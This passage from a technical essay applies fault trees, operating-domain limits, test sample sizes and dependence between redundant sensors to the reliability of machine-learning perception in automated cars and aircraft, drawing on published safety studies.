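subject to: the sum of P(K), over all minimal cut sets K that contain no member of H, is at most the budget.

Any cut set that exceeds the budget alone must contain an excluded condition. The probabilities of the others matter only through their sum. Finding the best choice of H can take a computer a very long time when there are many conditions, but ten conditions give only 1,024 choices, and a program can try them all. If a large tree has too many cut sets to list, an analyst can look for the most probable ones first, which *Fault Tree Analysis* (2020) formulates as an optimisation problem for a logic solver.

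Each exclusion changes the mix of the remaining driving, so the probabilities need recalculating. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night and heavy rain falls only by day. Excluding the night would raise the share of encounters in heavy rain from 5 to 10 per cent and make a double miss twice as likely per encounter. The car would have as many encounters in heavy rain as before, but fewer safe ones.

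Excluding some kinds of weather cannot remove {C₀, L₀}, because it contains no environmental condition, so weather limits alone cannot bring the failure rate below its 2 per million. If the budget were 1 per million, the car would exceed it in every kind of weather the tree distinguishes, and the developer would need a better network or a third sensor. The minimum rate can be higher for a broader top event. In the first tree for this car, the brake controller failed in 10 per million encounters. If the top event were a failure to brake, with a budget of 10 per million, the controller would use up the entire budget and the ordinary double misses would push the total over it. No weather limit could then bring the car within budget until someone found a better controller.

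But the floor depends on how the analyst has drawn the tree, because some of the ordinary misses may occur mainly under a condition that the tree leaves out. If the developer finds that most ordinary misses happen above 30 kilometres per hour, splitting C₀ and L₀ by speed turns part of the floor into cut sets that a speed limit can remove. Developers can use data as well as expert judgement to find such conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a method for deriving an operating domain purely from data, on the grounds that experts find it increasingly hard to write one for complex systems.

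### Keeping the car inside the limit

If an operating limit excludes rain, something must detect the rain and stop the automated driving, and it can fail to do so. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* makes this part of the proof of safety, which is incomplete until the developer has shown that the system will not leave its domain.

In the tree, the event "heavy rain" becomes "heavy rain, and the monitor misses it", or R·M. The three rainy cut sets come back, each multiplied by the probability m that the monitor misses heavy rain. Averaged over the encounters in which the car is still driving itself, the budget requires

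(0.95 × 0.000002 + 0.05 × m × 0.00417) / (0.95 + 0.05 × m) ≤ 0.00001

The numerator adds up the double misses in dry weather and in unnoticed rain. The denominator is the share of encounters that the car handles itself, assuming for now that the monitor never reports rain in dry weather. Solving for m gives 0.0365, so the monitor may miss at most about 3.7 per cent of rainy encounters. Dividing by all encounters would give 3.9 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts encounters in which the car was not driving.

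False alarms don't endanger anyone directly, but they reduce the share of rainy encounters the monitor is allowed to miss. If it also shuts the system down in a tenth of dry encounters, that share falls to 3.3 per cent, because there is less safe driving to average over.

Delay also counts as missing. If a heavy shower lasts twenty minutes, the monitor takes 30 seconds to recognise it, and the driver takes another 15 seconds to take control, the car drives itself in heavy rain for 45 of the 1,200 seconds. That is 3.75 per cent, just over the allowance, even if the monitor recognises every shower.

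The calculation also assumes that the networks perform no worse in heavy rain the monitor misses than in other heavy rain. This is doubtful if the monitor estimates rain from the same camera images the pedestrian detector uses. Suppose the monitor misses only 2 per cent of rainy encounters, but each network misses pedestrians twice as often in those encounters as in heavy rain generally. A double miss is then four times as probable in them, and the average over admitted driving rises to almost 20 per million, twice the budget. A rain sensor on the windscreen may be a better monitor than a more accurate neural network, because its errors have different causes from the detector's.

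Once the monitor has reported rain, the car has to start what the standards call a handover to a person or a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is an attempt to stop the car where it endangers people as little as possible. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, stress that such a manoeuvre is not automatically safe. Some of them had simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it, and judged this unsafe under their assumptions.

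Brettin and colleagues also discuss handing the car to a remote operator when it reaches the edge of its domain, for instance at roadworks. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator cannot steer and the automated system is in a place it was not designed for. They therefore want the domain to end where the car can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. For a rain limit, this means stopping while the rain is still light enough for the car to find a safe place. The developer also needs a separate tree for accidents caused by stopping, because if the weather crosses the limit ten times a day, the stops could create more danger than the limit removes.

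Limits can also change with the state of the car. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an automated vehicle with a failed part should continue in a smaller domain, the restricted operational domain. Brettin and colleagues relate its example of a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle can no longer use its full domain, but it may still be able to finish its trip. A car that can see only half as far can still stop in time at between half and 70 per cent of its former speed, depending on how much of the stopping distance it covers before it starts to brake. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a working proof of concept in which the vehicle changes its own representation of the domain as its capabilities change.

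The developer can work out these smaller domains in advance by marking the failed part's event as certain and solving the fault tree again. If the lidar has failed, L has a probability of one, and the cut sets shrink to {C₀} and {R, Cᵣ}. Even in dry weather the camera network alone misses 1,000 pedestrians per million, a hundred times the budget, so no weather limit helps and the car has to stop. A dirty lidar window is less serious. If it raises the lidar's ordinary miss rate from 0.002 to 0.008, the dry domain still meets the budget, at 8 misses per million. But the rain monitor's allowed miss rate falls below 1 per cent, so a car whose monitor misses 3 per cent would have to shut down earlier, perhaps in light rain, to leave a margin.

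### Average budgets and limits on every condition

The budget of 10 per million has so far been an average over all admitted driving, which can hide a high miss rate in rare conditions. Suppose that freezing fog accompanies one encounter in 100,000 and that both networks miss the same half of the pedestrians in it. Fog then adds 5 double misses per million encounters to the 2 in ordinary dry weather. The total of 7 is within the budget, so the procedure admits freezing fog, even though a pedestrian in that fog has a 50% chance of being missed by both networks, 50,000 times the average the budget allows.

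If the budget applied to every condition separately, the cars would exceed it in fog, however rare fog is. The choice between limiting the average and limiting each condition is partly a moral one. The average is a good thing to care about because it determines how many people the cars hit in total. But someone who walks to work through a foggy valley every winter gains little from the cars' good record in sunshine elsewhere.

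An average also has a practical drawback, because it changes with the mix of conditions. In a town where one encounter in a thousand is in freezing fog, the same car would have about 500 double misses per million. A limit on each condition gives the same result in both places, because it doesn't depend on how often fog occurs.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, largely take this approach. They study the distance a car must keep to be able to stop behind the car ahead, which depends on grip, slope, curvature and the brakes of both cars. If a car always kept the distance needed on an icy hill, it would leave such a long gap on a dry, flat road that few people would want it. So they divide the domain into small parts, called micro-domains, and require a proof of safety for each. Probability applies only to whether the micro-domain the car has selected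 matches the road it is on. This remaining uncertainty corresponds to m in the pedestrian example.

The distance formula leaves out probability distributions by design, since including them would undo much of the benefit of having a proof. Probability can't be left out for a pedestrian detector, because it misses some people even when the car has identified the conditions perfectly. Each condition therefore needs its own permitted miss rate rather than a proof that misses are impossible.

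Limits on every condition also have a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a condition. "Freezing fog" is a reasonable one, but an analyst could divide it further, into cases such as "freezing fog, with a pedestrian in a grey coat behind a parked van". If the analyst keeps dividing, every car will eventually have a condition in which it always fails to detect the pedestrian, so no car could pass. A regulator therefore needs a fixed list of conditions, and would probably want both an average budget for the total harm and a looser ceiling for each condition on the list.

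The choice also affects how many rainy encounters the monitor can miss. In the average calculation, it can miss up to 3.7 per cent of them because dry driving compensates. If the budget must hold for rainy encounters alone, counting those in which the monitor has already stopped the automated driving, then m × 0.00417 must be at most 0.00001. The monitor can then miss only about 0.24 per cent, a limit fifteen times stricter.

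### How BMW derives a failure probability

The budget in the example was arbitrary. For a real system, developers usually start from the safety record of human drivers. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use two benchmarks from earlier work, 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from the US accident rate and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from German motorways. They then divide the permitted rate among the ways in which perception can go wrong, treating these as mutually exclusive so that they can add the rates. Adding is conservative however the contributions depend on each other. This is also true of adding the probabilities of cut sets, but multiplying the probabilities within a cut set can underestimate the risk if the events are dependent.

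Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the whole process of deriving a requirement from accident statistics. Their framework guided the development and approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The driver can look away but must take over on request. They warn that their worked examples sacrifice some realism for clarity, especially in the numbers.

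The general criterion is that the system must on average cause fewer injuries than human drivers, with a safety factor on top. In the example figures, human drivers have 10 fatalities in a billion hours, a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each hazardous scenario receives a share of the permitted total, and the engineers can move shares between scenarios as they learn how well the system copes with each. For short scenarios that call for a reaction, the risk is

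injury rate = scenario rate × probability that the system fails × probability of a collision × probability of injury

One such scenario is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car ahead steers around it, and the automated car has to react in time. The example assumes that this happens once in 50 operating hours, a rate of 0.02 per hour, that a failure to react always ends in a collision, and that one such collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would cause 0.002 deaths per hour. With a budget of 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for this scenario, a tenth of the human fatality rate in the same figures, the permitted probability of failure is

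1 × 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million such encounters. Werling and colleagues conclude that no single sensor can be expected to meet this, and propose three channels, using radar, camera and lidar, with emergency braking when at least two request it.

The engineers leave weather out of this step because rain makes a failure more likely but does not change what happens after one. They include it later, when they model how well the sensors perform. The permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷ is therefore an average over all the weather the domain allows. In the sample product definition, the system does not operate in rain and asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops in its lane.

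The formula also includes the rate at which the scenario occurs, which the budget per encounter left out. An operating limit can reduce this rate as well as the probability of failure. If the developer excluded the stretches of road where half of the blocked lanes occur, without losing much driving time, the permitted probability of failure would double to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Similarly, when the budget is per hour, every cut set in the pedestrian example includes the presence of a pedestrian, so confining the car to roads closed to pedestrians lowers even the floor.

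Some scenarios lead to no requirement. Werling and colleagues consider a tree falling into the gap between the automated car and the car ahead, which happens at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the system does not react and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injury is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which they accept.

If a risk is unacceptable and the requirement looks out of reach, the remaining option is to change the product's definition. For example, engineers working on a system that changes lanes automatically calculate how rarely it may make a dangerous lane change, find the number unrealistic for the planned sensors, and advise against offering the function. Excluding heavy rain is the same kind of decision. Werling and colleagues think such changes are usually the most powerful way to reduce risk.

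They add, however, that if the benchmark is the human driver, a smaller domain may come with a smaller budget, because people also have fewer accidents in easy conditions. Suppose the 10 per million in the pedestrian example reflected human performance in all weather, and human performance in the dry justified no more than 6. The dry domain would still pass at 2 per million, but the rain monitor could miss only 1.8 per cent of rainy encounters, half the previous limit.

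## Estimating how often a learned component fails under stated conditions

The pedestrian example used invented miss probabilities, such as 0.04 for the camera network's extra misses in heavy rain. A developer has to estimate the real ones from tests. Each basic event needs a probability of failure per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the component has to do its job. For a pedestrian detector, each encounter with a pedestrian is a demand. As the day and night example showed, the probability holds only for a stated condition and mix of inputs.

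If the test encounters have the same mix as those on the road, the developer can estimate the failure rate just by counting the misses. But good components rarely fail, so there are few misses to count.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a network detects the pedestrian in all n test encounters. Its miss probability p may still be above zero, because a network that seldom misses will often get through n encounters without a miss. If the encounters are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for p at 95 per cent confidence:

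(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the developer can claim that p is below 0.003. Claiming that p is below 0.001 takes 3,000 encounters without a miss. A network with a true miss rate of 0.001 would pass that test only one time in twenty, so in practice the true rate has to be several times lower than the claimed one. To show directly that two networks together miss no more than 10 pedestrians per million, the developer would need 300,000 encounters in which the networks never both miss the same pedestrian.

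Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead. They assume that before the test every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then update this with the results. After k misses in n encounters, the mean of the updated distribution is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no tests, this gives one half, and it approaches the observed rate k/n as the data accumulate. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, it is 1/1,002, or about 0.001, a third of the upper limit above. The upper limit is a value that p probably does not exceed, while the mean is the probability of a miss at the next encounter. The mean is better for a fault tree because multiplying two upper limits would overstate the probability of a double miss about ninefold. For a component that works continuously, such as lane estimation, the formula is (k + 1)/T, where T is the time tested. After 2,000 hours without a failure, the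 estimated rate is one failure in 2,000 hours.

All these formulas require independent trials. Ten seconds of video may contain 300 images of a single encounter, which count as only one trial. Even 3,000 encounters at the same ten crossings are weak evidence about an eleventh crossing.

### Dividing the domain into cells

Operating limits require a separate estimate for each condition, so the developer has to divide the domain into cells and test in each. To claim a miss rate of 0.001 in each of the 1,350 combinations from the valet parking study, the developer would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss in each combination, or about 4 million in total. Rare conditions also take a long time to find. If heavy rain accompanies 5 per cent of encounters, it takes 60,000 encounters in ordinary driving to collect 3,000 rainy ones. If freezing fog accompanies one in 100,000, it takes 300 million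 encounters to collect the same number.

A limit on the average failure probability allows weaker evidence for rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one encounter in 1,000, a double-miss probability of 0.001 in that condition adds only 1 per million to the average, and 3,000 encounters in that condition are enough to support the 0.001 figure. Supporting a claim of 1 per million for a condition that is always present would take 3 million encounters. A developer who has to meet the same limit in every condition needs as many encounters in the rare conditions as in the common ones.

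The Bayesian mean depends on how finely the developer divides the domain. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, it is 1/3,002, or about 0.0003. If the developer splits the same encounters evenly among ten equally common conditions, the mean for each condition is 1/302, or about 0.003, and the overall average is the same. The estimate rises about tenfold because the assumption that every value of p is equally likely is now applied ten times, once for each condition. The higher estimate is safer, but a developer can lower it by merging conditions.

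Testing many cells also makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. If a hundred cells all had a miss rate exactly at the limit, about five would pass a test that allows no misses. A developer who admits every cell that passes will probably admit a few that should have been excluded.

### Three sensors and a hundredfold saving

A developer can reduce the number of test encounters by testing the parts separately and calculating the failure probability of the whole system. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian, so one false detection cannot cause braking and one miss cannot prevent it. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The Bayesian mean estimates of their miss probabilities are therefore 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

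The car fails to brake if any two sensors miss, so the minimal cut sets are the three pairs. The exact probability, with a correction for encounters in which all three miss, is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the engineers tested only whether the car brakes, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues therefore claim a hundredfold reduction in test data, which holds only if the sensors miss independently of each other.

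When Werling and colleagues later reuse these counts, they give the three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, a tenth of their correct values. Putting those figures into the voting formula would make the car look a hundred times safer than the correct values would.

Even 1,000 encounters can be hard to collect. In BMW's example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once in 50 hours of driving, so collecting 1,000 cases would take 50,000 hours. The engineers instead re-enact the situation on a test track. They draw the speed, angle and position for each run at random from a distribution fitted to data from customers' cars, so that the runs have the same mix of conditions as the road. But this works only for the variables in those data. If the data don't include the colour of the blocking vehicle, the test vehicles may all be white.

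### Finding the conditions that matter

Before dividing the domain, a developer needs to know which conditions affect the component enough to justify separate cells. Werling and colleagues use factor screening, a standard method for designing experiments. Experts list the possible influences and choose a low and a high value for each. The team then runs combinations of these values on a test track and fits a formula to the results.

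Their example concerns the distance at which a sensor detects the blocking vehicle. The team varies four factors: the vehicle's offset (0.5 or 1.5 metres), its angle (0 or 30 degrees), the automated car's speed (8 or 17 metres per second) and rain (0 or 3 millimetres per hour). They first change one factor at a time while keeping the others at their low values. They run these five combinations 20 times each, for 100 experiments, and only offset and speed appear to matter. They then run all 16 combinations 6 times each, for 96 experiments. This time the angle and its interaction with speed also matter, and the estimates are about a third more precise.

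The data are simulated, so the right answer is known:

distance = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here x₁ is the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, and each is −1 at its low value and +1 at its high value. The two terms containing the angle cancel at low speed and add up to −4x₂ at high speed. The one-at-a-time test changes the angle only at low speed, where it has no effect, so more runs would not have helped.

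Interactions like this one are useful for setting operating limits. The automated car cannot control another vehicle's angle, but in this example the angle does not matter if the car drives slowly.

A screening result applies only to the range the team tested. Three millimetres of rain per hour is barely moderate by the classes in the valet parking study, where heavy rain starts at 7.7. Testing at 3 millimetres is enough for a system that does not operate in rain, but a developer who wants to allow operation in heavy rain has to test in it. The number of combinations doubles with each added factor and reaches 1,024 with ten, so engineers usually test a selection and assume that interactions among many factors are negligible.

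Werling and colleagues measure detection distance rather than counting hits and misses because a late detection may still reduce the speed of a collision. They feed the fitted distributions into a simulation of the whole scenario. In their example, the first result is about ten times the injury budget for all scenarios combined, mainly because of high speed. Lowering the speed limit everywhere would make the system available too rarely. But the fleet data show that vehicles usually intrude into the car's lane because the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. This limit depends on neighbouring traffic, which a list of weather conditions would have omitted.

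### The Liverpool reliability model

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe a model that takes the division into cells much further. Most of them work at the University of Liverpool. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier gives the wrong label to the next input. It uses an operational profile, a distribution that gives the probability of each input in actual use. If the input space has m cells, the estimate is

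λ = Op₁ · λ₁ + Op₂ · λ₂ + … + Opₘ · λₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into cell i and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input in that cell wrong.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. The distance between the closest examples with different labels shows how small the cells must be.
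2. Estimate each cell's share of the inputs from operational data.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count the wrong labels.
4. Add up the results, weighted by the shares, and calculate the uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a classifier that sorts points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. With 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error is 0.0030 and the weighted average is 0.0049. The weighted average is higher because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

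The classifier's error rate on ordinary test points is 0.018, almost four times the model's upper bound of 0.0049. If the test points follow the operational profile, this error rate directly estimates the probability that the model bounds. The printed bound also matches the model's formula only if the figure listed as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.009, still only half the test error.

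One likely reason for the gap is that the method gives any cell without a labelled example the label that the classifier itself chooses most often there. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when the classifier performs very badly in some regions. An operating limit should exclude those same regions.

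Images are harder because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of almost 200,000 numbers, which creates too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues compress each image to eight numbers with another neural network, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test only a random sample of cells around known images.

Dong and colleagues' main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. They draw a fault tree for the loss of a safe distance to the equipment, with misclassification as one of its basic events. In principle, the tree can be used to derive the classifier's maximum acceptable error rate, but this requires a limit on how often the top event may occur. Dong and colleagues suggest basing that limit on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, though they note that there may be too little data on it.

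Another case study uses a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images so that small changes in the input affect the output less. Adversarial training had lowered the estimated error in the underwater simulation, but on the robot it reduced average detection precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They take this result as a warning that such training can make a component less reliable.

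The model rests on seven assumptions, including that the data represent actual use and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. It covers only classification. They leave object location, tracking and the timing of detections to future work, although a pedestrian detector that gives the right label too late has still failed.

### From a fault tree to a runway detector

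In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) start with the failure rate that the fault tree requires of a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their hazard analysis and fault tree allow the network to fail in one approach out of 10,000. The limit is this lenient because the aircraft has other sources of guidance and checks the network's output.

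To estimate the actual probability, they describe the operating domain by distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles, and angle of descent, and assign each a probability distribution. An algorithm chooses simulated test cases. After each result, it updates a statistical model that predicts where in the domain the network fails, and uses the model to choose the next case. Weighting the predicted failures by the probability of each distance and angle gives the overall failure probability.

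For illustration, Durand and colleagues stop the algorithm after only 33 iterations and estimate a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the permitted value. They suggest that the operator could then meet the requirement by using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. This operating limit is derived from a fault tree, but they do not report a recalculated probability for the smaller domain. Under their assumed distribution, about 18 per cent of cases lie beyond 2 nautical miles. The remaining cases would meet the requirement only if that 18 per cent accounted for more than 98 per cent of the estimated failure probability.

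The requirement and the estimate also seem to use different units. The requirement is per approach, but each simulated case is a single image at one distance and angle. In a real approach, the camera takes many images as the aircraft descends through all the distances. Someone therefore has to decide how many missed images make a failed approach, and at what distance misses start to count.

The method relies on the simulator and on the statistical model used to interpolate between tested points, because there are far too few real data to confirm the result. The separate test set contains 3,488 images from nine flights. If the images were independent and the network detected the runway in all of them, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability, nine times the permitted value. If each flight counts as one trial, nine successes give an upper limit of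 28 per cent.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

The distance from the runway is an obvious condition to test. Other conditions may be missing from the list altogether, and this problem is easier to see once one separates the operating domains of the system and its parts from the data used for training. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, do this for a planned aviation standard. Their example is a component that works during take-off:

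| | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System's domain | Conditions in which the aircraft must work | All permitted combinations of speed and altitude |
| Component's domain | The part of it assigned to the component, including the software around the network | Take-off at up to Mach 0.4, between −1,300 and 15,000 feet |
| Network's domain | Conditions in which the network itself may be used | The same, but only from sea level upwards |
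| Training distribution | The data used to fit the network, with their frequencies | Recorded take-offs, at whatever air temperatures prevailed |

The network's domain stops at sea level because there are too few data from lower airports. Below sea level, the software around the network has to use another method. The domain the engineers specify can also differ from the one the component ends up working in. For example, heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if the engineers overlooked them, the component will operate at speeds outside its specification.

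The mix of inputs a component receives in use may be quite different from the mix in its training data. Developers often collect training data evenly across categories so that the network also learns the rare ones. If they built the test set the same way, half day and half night, they would overstate the miss rate of the camera network in the earlier example more than fourfold, because only a tenth of its encounters in use happen at night.

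Sometimes developers choose the training data to match the operating domain. Durand and colleagues train the runway detector on every runway where they expect the aircraft to land, including 65 airports and the alternates for diversions. They call this "healthy" overfitting. This makes it sensible to limit operation to those runways, but adding a destination requires new data and probably a new estimate of the failure rate.

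### Failures without a named condition

Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside a domain as described by its current parameters but would lie outside it if another parameter were added. In their example, the take-off domain includes only speed and altitude. On an unusually warm day, the same speed corresponds to a different Mach number, so the network receives a valid input but gives an answer meant for other conditions. A monitor that checks speed and altitude does not detect the problem. Kaakai and colleagues note that if engineers could detect such data during operation, they would already have added the missing parameter to the domain.

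Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object more generally to the usual way of describing domains. People divide the world into conditions such as rain, fog and darkness, but a network receives arrays of numbers, and what is difficult for people may not be difficult for the network. In one of their examples, an object detector labels a painting on a building as a bus. They think adding conditions and training data fills only some of the gaps and can create false confidence. They propose examining the network to find the domain in which it actually works, and looking for protective measures elsewhere in the system before retraining the network.

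Ryan and McDermid's short position paper includes no experiment, and they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use. The painted bus failure does have a condition that can be named, "murals of vehicles", but nobody is likely to think of it before seeing the mistake.

A developer can check how much the named conditions explain. In an illustrative example by Werling and colleagues, again using simulated data, a formula based on the offset, angle and speed explains about 48 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance. The rest looks like random noise. With a real component, some of that noise may come from unlisted conditions. If the misses within one cell cluster at certain places or times, the cell probably needs to be divided further.

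A developer can estimate a failure probability without identifying every condition that causes failures. If the test encounters represent actual use, they include murals and dark coats in the right proportions, and the count of misses includes those they cause. But the developer cannot write operating limits that exclude a condition nobody has identified, so its failures remain among the ordinary misses (C₀ and L₀ in the pedestrian tree). If the limits don't mention murals, the car could also be moved to a city with more of them, where the estimate would no longer hold.

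Retraining may remove one weakness and add another, so the old failure probabilities no longer apply. The developer can save some work by recording raw sensor data during track tests, as BMW's engineers do, and running the new software on the recordings. The estimate remains fair only if nobody has trained the network on those recordings, so Werling et al. and Durand et al. both restrict developers' access to the test data.

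### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can usually state the range of a single parameter, but they find it harder to say how parameters combine. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* derives the combinations from recorded conditions that are known to belong to the domain. Each record is a point, such as a particular speed, altitude and visibility. Around it, the method places a bell-shaped function that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, it combines the values of these functions:

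α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

This formula has the same form as the rule for an OR gate. If two records contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others almost nothing, the result, α, is 0.7. A condition belongs to the domain if α reaches a threshold. If a condition known to lie outside the domain gets too high a value, the method narrows the nearby functions until the value is low enough.

Unlike simple ranges for each parameter, the resulting domain can have an irregular shape and leave out gaps between groups of records. But α measures closeness to recorded conditions, not the probability that a component works. The developer sets the threshold by deciding how many legitimate conditions the domain may wrongly exclude. Wrongly including a bad condition matters more for safety, and the method can correct that mistake only where someone has already recorded such a condition.

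The method also merges near-identical records, so the shape of the domain does not depend on how often each condition occurred. A fault tree needs those frequencies, so the developer has to estimate them separately. Someone still has to choose the parameters. For example, the method cannot find that certain take-off speeds belong to the domain only on cool days unless the records include air temperature.

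## Why multiplying failure probabilities can go wrong

A developer can save many test encounters by testing the camera and lidar networks separately and multiplying their miss rates, but the product equals the probability that both miss only if the misses are independent. Independence means that P(L given C) = P(L), where C is a miss by the camera network and L is a miss by the lidar network.

The misses are conditionally independent, given the weather, if this equation holds within each kind of weather. In the pedestrian example, this is true by assumption in both heavy rain and dry weather, but the misses are dependent over all encounters. Heavy rain is present in only 5 per cent of encounters but in 68 per cent of the camera network's misses. A camera miss is therefore evidence of heavy rain, in which the lidar network misses about one pedestrian in ten. When the camera network misses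 a pedestrian, the probability that the lidar network does too is 7 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent over all encounters.

### The covariance term

The exact probability for an AND gate with two inputs is

P(C and L) = P(C) · P(L) + Cov(C, L)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. An event can be treated as a quantity that is 1 in encounters where it happens and 0 in those where it does not. The covariance of two events is then the average of the product of these numbers minus the product of their averages, and it is zero exactly when the events are independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the same formula for two programs whose failures are completely known.

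Averaged over all weather, the camera network misses 0.30% of pedestrians and the lidar network misses 0.70%. Multiplying these rates gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, but the true probability that both miss is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times higher. The covariance between their misses accounts for nine tenths of the true probability. An analyst who counts the rain twice in the tree gets the same wrong figure, as does one who leaves rain out and multiplies the suppliers' average miss rates.

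If misses are independent within each kind of weather, and r is the share of encounters in heavy rain, the covariance is

Cov(C, L) = r(1 − r) · (camera's miss rate in rain − in the dry) · (lidar's miss rate in rain − in the dry)

or 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.040 × 0.100 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. It is positive because rain makes both networks worse. If rain affected only one of them, the other's bracket would be zero and multiplying the averages would be fine. That is why the earlier example of day and night caused no trouble, since the lidar network there missed one pedestrian in fifty at any hour.

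The two averages alone set only loose limits on the double-miss rate. As Jahanian notes, a combination of events can be no more probable than its least probable member, which here is the camera miss. The double-miss rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 3,000 per million, and the product, 21, is near the bottom of that range.

For an OR gate the error goes the other way. Suppose the car braked only when both networks reported a pedestrian, so that a single miss was enough to prevent braking. Then

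P(C or L) = P(C) + P(L) − P(C and L)

Underestimating the last term makes the OR gate's result too high. Assuming independence gives 0.00997, and the correct figure is 0.00978. The absolute error is about 0.00019, the same as for the AND gate, but it is only 2 per cent of the OR gate's output. Ignoring positive dependence therefore only slightly overestimates the risk from single points of failure, but it can seriously underestimate the risk that redundant components fail together. Negative dependence, where one miss makes the other less likely, reverses the direction of both errors.

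### Dependence that remains in dry weather

Excluding heavy rain from the operating domain removes the dependence that rain causes. Other causes may remain. Suppose that 1 per cent of dry encounters involve an unusual object, such as furniture that the pedestrian is pushing on a trolley. In those encounters the camera network misses with probability 0.05 and the lidar network with probability 0.10. The averages over all dry encounters are still 0.001 and 0.002, so neither network looks any worse than before when tested alone. But the unusual encounters by themselves contribute

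0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

to the probability of a double miss. All the other dry encounters add only about 0.5 per million, for a total of about 50 per million. The earlier calculation put the dry domain at 2 per million and approved it against a budget of 10. In fact the car exceeds its budget fivefold, in the weather that was supposed to be safe, and no stricter rain limit will help.

Separate tests would probably not reveal the problem. Among 3,000 dry encounters, the developer can expect about 30 with an unusual object. The camera network will miss one or two of those pedestrians and the lidar network about three, and the probability that any pedestrian is missed by both is 14 per cent. Testing the networks together in 300,000 encounters, the number needed to demonstrate the budget directly, would produce about 15 double misses, but the multiplication was meant to replace that test.

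Once someone has noticed the trolleys, the analyst can add them to the tree as a separate event and calculate with and without them. The remaining misses may still have a shared cause, perhaps dark clothing or low sun. Misses can also be dependent within a condition that the tree names. For example, if cloudbursts make up a fifth of heavy rain, and each network misses three times as often in them as in the rest, double misses in heavy rain are about a third more frequent than the product of the two average rates.

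### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system uses the output on which most of the programs agree. Proponents hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that working separately does not guarantee that the programs fail independently.

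They imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty of the input. The argument then takes a few lines:

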